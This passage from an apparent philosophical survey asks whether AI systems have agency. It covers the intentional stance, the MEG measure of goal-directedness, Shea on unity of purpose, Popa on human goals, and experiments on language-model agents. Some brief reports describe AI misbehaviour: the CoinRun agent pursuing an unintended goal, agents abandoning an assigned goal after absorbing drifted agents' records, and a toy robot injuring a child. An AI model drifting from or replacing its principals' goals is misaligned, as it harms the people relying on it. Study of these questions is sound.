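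Berkich also argues that Baker's idea of programming was too narrow. He compares it to notching a route into a plastic disk for a wind-up toy car to follow. Real machines can sense obstacles, learn by trial and error, and write further programs. The Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity received their destinations from mission control but built their own maps and chose their own routes. This shows that a machine can use information that no programmer supplied. It doesn't fully answer Baker, because a machine that learns may still be following rules, including rules for changing its rules. Berkich's point about the caveman is therefore more important. He accepts that the rovers form only the crudest intentions, and that someone still has to show that a computer can have beliefs and desires.

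### Ends that predict behaviour

In Daniel Dennett's account, we take the *intentional stance* towards a system when we treat it as having beliefs and desires and work out what it would be rational for it to do. Dennett counts anything whose behaviour we can predict and explain in this way as an intentional system, "whatever its innards", so on his view we do not need to ask whether a machine has the right kind of inner states.

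The usual worry is that this lets in too much, since we can say that a thermostat wants the room at 20 degrees and believes it is too cold. An interpretationist can reply that ascribing ends must do some predictive work. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn this into a number, which they call *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG. To calculate it for a given utility function:

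1. Specify the agent's decisions, what it can observe before making each one, and how the outcomes depend on them.
2. For each level of expected utility that some policy could reach, find the policy that reaches exactly that level and is otherwise as random as possible. These policies cover every degree of competence without adding unnecessary assumptions.
3. Find the one that best predicts the agent's actual choices, scoring each prediction by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the choice the agent made.
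4. Subtract the score of a blind guess that gives every option the same probability.

If *π* is the agent's policy, *Π* is the set of policies from the second step, *d* is a decision with *n* options, and *s* is what the agent observes before making it, then:

MEG(*π*) = max over *π′* in *Π* of E[ Σ ( log *π′*(*d* | *s*) − log(1/*n*) ) ]

The sum runs over the agent's decisions, and E is the average when the agent follows *π*.

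In the paper's example, a mouse stands in the middle of a passage, with cheese either to the left or to the right with equal probability. Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The policy that best predicts its behaviour also does so 80 per cent of the time, and scores 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. A blind guess scores log 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference between the two scores, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would have a goal-directedness of 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

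Doubling every utility doesn't change the score, and the score is zero for anything the agent can't affect. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the cheese's location predicts its behaviour equally well. An easy goal produces a lower score than a hard one, even if the agent always reaches it, because reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent was optimising for it.

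Suppose a thermostat reads "cold" half the time and "warm" half the time, and always switches the heater on or off accordingly. Its goal-directedness towards a comfortable room is 0.69, the same as the perfect mouse's. A chess program that finds the only winning move among 30 legal ones scores log 30, or about 3.4, for that move. The higher score is stronger evidence of a goal, but the measure has no threshold above which a system counts as an agent.

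The measure also does not always distinguish ends from means. MacDermott and colleagues prove that an agent sometimes scores at least as high for an intermediate result as for the final one. Suppose a delivery robot decides whether to ring a doorbell, and once we know whether the bell rang, knowing the robot's decision doesn't help us predict whether the door opened. The robot then scores at least as high for the bell ringing as for the door opening, even if it rings only to be let in.

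An agent's goal-directedness score also depends on which variables the goal is about. If we allow any utility function over an agent's own outputs, every deterministic agent gets the maximum score, since we can invent a goal of producing exactly the outputs it produces. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces would reveal little. We need to look at something the text affects, such as the files on a disk.

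Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective. They say we measure only how well a formal model fits a system. They ask whether a mouse wants a particular piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, which is the same problem Kermit presented when he caught the wrong fly. They also imagine two mice that watch each other while choosing where to go. Each mouse's choice then depends on the other's, and the calculations that can handle this grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

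MacDermott and colleagues could accept much of this, since they say the score measures the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides. A score can depend on the variables and still be a matter of fact once we have chosen them. But the score measures only how well a goal predicts behaviour, so a system could score highly without containing anything that represents the goal.

### Representations and unity of purpose

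Realists about representation hold that agency takes more than a pattern of behaviour, and that an agent's goals and beliefs are real internal states that it uses in choosing what to do. Shea (2025), in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, argues that realists should also require some unity among an agent's goals, but doesn't argue that realism is correct. The intentional stance already requires some coherence, because it lets us ascribe goals to a system only if its behaviour makes reasonable sense as a whole. A realist can identify each representation separately, so a system could represent many goals and keep undoing its own work.

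In *Representation and Agency*, Shea describes a guest at a buffet who wants food but also wants his friends to think well of him. The guest needs a fairly stable way of weighing these goals against each other. If he keeps filling his plate and putting everything back, he will achieve neither, however well he calculates each step. Shea concludes that a system becomes more of an agent as its mechanisms for keeping its goals coherent become more sophisticated.

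People are also inconsistent, so a strict requirement of unity would exclude them. Shea agrees that substantial incoherence is normal in human action and treats unity as a matter of degree. A thermostat with one setting has no competing goals, so it needs no mechanism for reconciling them. The fact that it never works against itself therefore doesn't show that the requirement is too easy to meet.

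We can now look for evidence of representations inside some systems. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model that OpenAI released in 2025, to move through a grid to a goal square. They then trained other programs, called probes, to read information from the model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map, with the approximate positions of the model and the goal, and plans several steps long. The model's moves were broadly consistent with the map and plans.

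The fact that we can read information off a system's internal state doesn't show that the system uses it. We can tell a tree's age from its rings, but the tree does nothing with them. Arghal and colleagues cite earlier work on a model trained on the board game Othello, whose internal record of the board did have a causal role. Together these findings make it harder to say that language models contain nothing like a representation of their surroundings, though they leave open whether such representations are beliefs.

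### Whose ends they are

Popa, in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, allows that some artificial systems have minimal agency even if they have no mental representations, but argues that the goals they pursue belong to people. Her main example is software that monitors a user's mental health. It might learn new warning signs and set itself sub-goals, such as getting the user to call a helpline. These serve the goal its designers chose, which is to improve the user's health. An animal's goals of survival and reproduction don't depend on a designer, even if the animal can't represent those goals.

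One might object that no animal chose its goals either. O'Brien (2019), in *Intentional agency*, suggests that an intentional agent needs some independence from its desires, whether they come from biology or from a designer, and that otherwise it is only a "site" where causes operate. Sheepdogs also make the contrast between animals and artificial systems less clear. Farmers bred and trained them to herd for human purposes, yet few people would say that only the farmer has the goal of keeping the flock together. Popa can reply that a sheepdog, unlike software, also has needs that humans did not give it.

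A harder case for Popa is a system that pursues something its designers never wanted. The first CoinRun agent carried on to the end of the level when its designers wanted it to get the coin. Their goal explains why the agent existed, but not where it went. Popa says that when a rover that learns to explore Mars falls into a hole, the fall undermines the goal for which people built it. That is a good way to judge the rover's success by its builders' goal. But to predict what a trained system will do next, we need to know which goal guides it, and its designers may be wrong about that.

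Acting independently of the designer isn't enough for intentional agency either. O'Brien imagines a computer that, in a certain state, has an 80 per cent chance of suppressing a desire its designer gave it and a 20 per cent chance of acting on it. The designer doesn't directly determine whether the computer acts on the desire, but it isn't clear that the computer controls this. It is hard to say what control would add. If control requires more than the right causal relations among a system's states, many philosophers would say that people don't have it.

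### Degrees, dimensions and thresholds

Longin proposes a scale of agency, with Davidson's demanding conception at one end and minimal agency at the other. For minimal agency, a system must be distinct from its surroundings, actively affect them, and do so according to some goal or norm. Even a single cell can meet these conditions, and Longin thinks that all artificial systems do too. He places other capacities between the two ends, such as the basic ability to track objects and goals that some psychologists attribute to young children.

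Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* describes a system's agency with a profile instead of a single scale. The profile covers goal-directedness, autonomy, direct impact on the world, long-term planning and acting for reasons. This means we don't have to rank a thermostat, which heats a room but can't plan, against a chess program that plans many moves ahead but only displays its moves on a screen.

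van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, defend a threshold. They say that an agent is something that things can be *up to*. It is up to a cat whether it pushes a glass off a table, but not whether it sheds hair. In their model, an agent's own history, its repertoire of possible behaviour and its environment always influence both its actions and its goals, which influence them in turn. They concluded in 2024 that the best language models did not yet meet this standard, but that a Smallville-like architecture combined with modules for using tools might.

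Some people want a threshold for intentional agency because we treat agents differently from machines. We give people responsibilities and trust them to understand why something is wrong, whereas we rely on machines and keep safeguards in place. Practical decisions often need a threshold, but different decisions can use different ones. For example, we trust a ten-year-old to feed the cat but not to drive a car.

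In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle reject both degrees and thresholds of agency if these measure something a system has by itself. Drawing on sociology and anthropology, they argue that agency is a status people attribute to one another and sometimes to machines, and that it varies with the observer and the setting. They warn that companies may gain from calling their products agents, because people may then blame the product instead of its maker. This is a good reason to ask who is attributing agency. The other questions are still worth asking, because whether a system keeps pursuing an end when someone blocks its usual route doesn't depend on what anyone calls it.

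### A thermostat, a chess program and a language-model agent

The table applies these positions to an ordinary thermostat, a chess program that searches ahead for good moves, and a current language-model agent with tools and memory.

| Position | Thermostat | Chess program | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidsonian argument | Not an agent | Not an agent | Not an agent |
| Baker's 1981 argument | Not an agent | Not an agent | Not an agent |
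| Intentional stance | Barely, since its wiring predicts it just as well | Yes, in chess | Yes, where it pursues an end steadily |
| Real representations with unity of purpose | Very little to represent or unify | Represents positions and has one main end | Represents much more, but with uneven unity |
| Popa's view | Not an agent | Doubtful, as it works only in chess | A minimal agent serving human ends |
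| van Lier and Muñoz-Gil's threshold | Not an agent | Not an agent | Possibly, depending on its memory and tools |

The thermostat and the chess program are predictable partly because each has only one thing to do. A language-model agent can pursue almost any goal someone describes to it, so its predictability depends heavily on how firmly it keeps to that goal.

In the experiments by Arghal and colleagues, the agent did no worse when they rotated or reflected the grid, which suggests that it was responding to the task rather than to familiar layouts. When a locked door blocked its way, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. But when they removed the door, the key, which resembled a goal, still sometimes drew the agent away from the real one. It picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of its attempts, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves were towards the key.

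Poor performance can come from a lack of ability as well as a lack of goal-directedness. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) tries to separate the two by measuring how far a model uses the abilities it has. If a model can do each part of a task when tested on it alone, but does worse on the whole task than those abilities would allow, the shortfall counts against its goal-directedness. Most of the models tested, which came from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, were not fully goal-directed.

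Agents may also stray from a goal over time, which researchers call *goal drift*. *Technical Report* (2025) found that drift depended less on the length of the preceding text than on the agent's tendency to continue patterns in it. Newer models seem to drift less. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), recent agents had to maximise a fictional hedge fund's profits in simulated trading, and they kept to this goal even under pressure to abandon it. But when the researchers gave them the records of weaker agents that had drifted, they often drifted too and did not return to the goal.

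This last result suggests that an agent's end depends partly on whatever text it is processing, and not only on something stable in the model. Similarly, a person who takes over a colleague's half-finished project may carry on with the colleague's mistakes. But a person usually has other long-standing ends, such as keeping her job, which give her a reason to notice that something is wrong. It seems fair to call current language-model agents goal-directed in many tasks, but to doubt that they have the stable purposes that Shea's account associates with more developed agency.

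### Responsibility and consciousness

Someone could accept that a language-model agent acts intentionally and still deny that it is responsible for what it does. O'Brien notes that philosophers already accept that some intentional agents, such as children and sophisticated animals, are not fully responsible. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, argue that courts can treat an AI system as having intent for legal purposes without treating it as a legal person. The law has long inferred or imputed intent to decide what has legal effect and whom to blame. Courts can then use existing rules, such as those that make employers liable for what their employees do at work, to attribute the system's conduct to identifiable people or companies.

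Whether an artificial system is conscious is a separate question from whether it can form intentions, although Baker's argument linked the two by making self-consciousness necessary for intention. Berkich argues that a robot may not need experiences to form intentions, but he doesn't claim that robots have experiences. If he is right, we can't infer that an agent feels anything from the fact that it pursues ends, or deny that it pursues ends because we doubt that it feels anything.

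Popa discusses a toy robot that learns to entertain a child by running around the flat, but injures the child. Even if the robot ran around intentionally and feels nothing, investigators still have to find out why its makers sold it without a safeguard against collisions.
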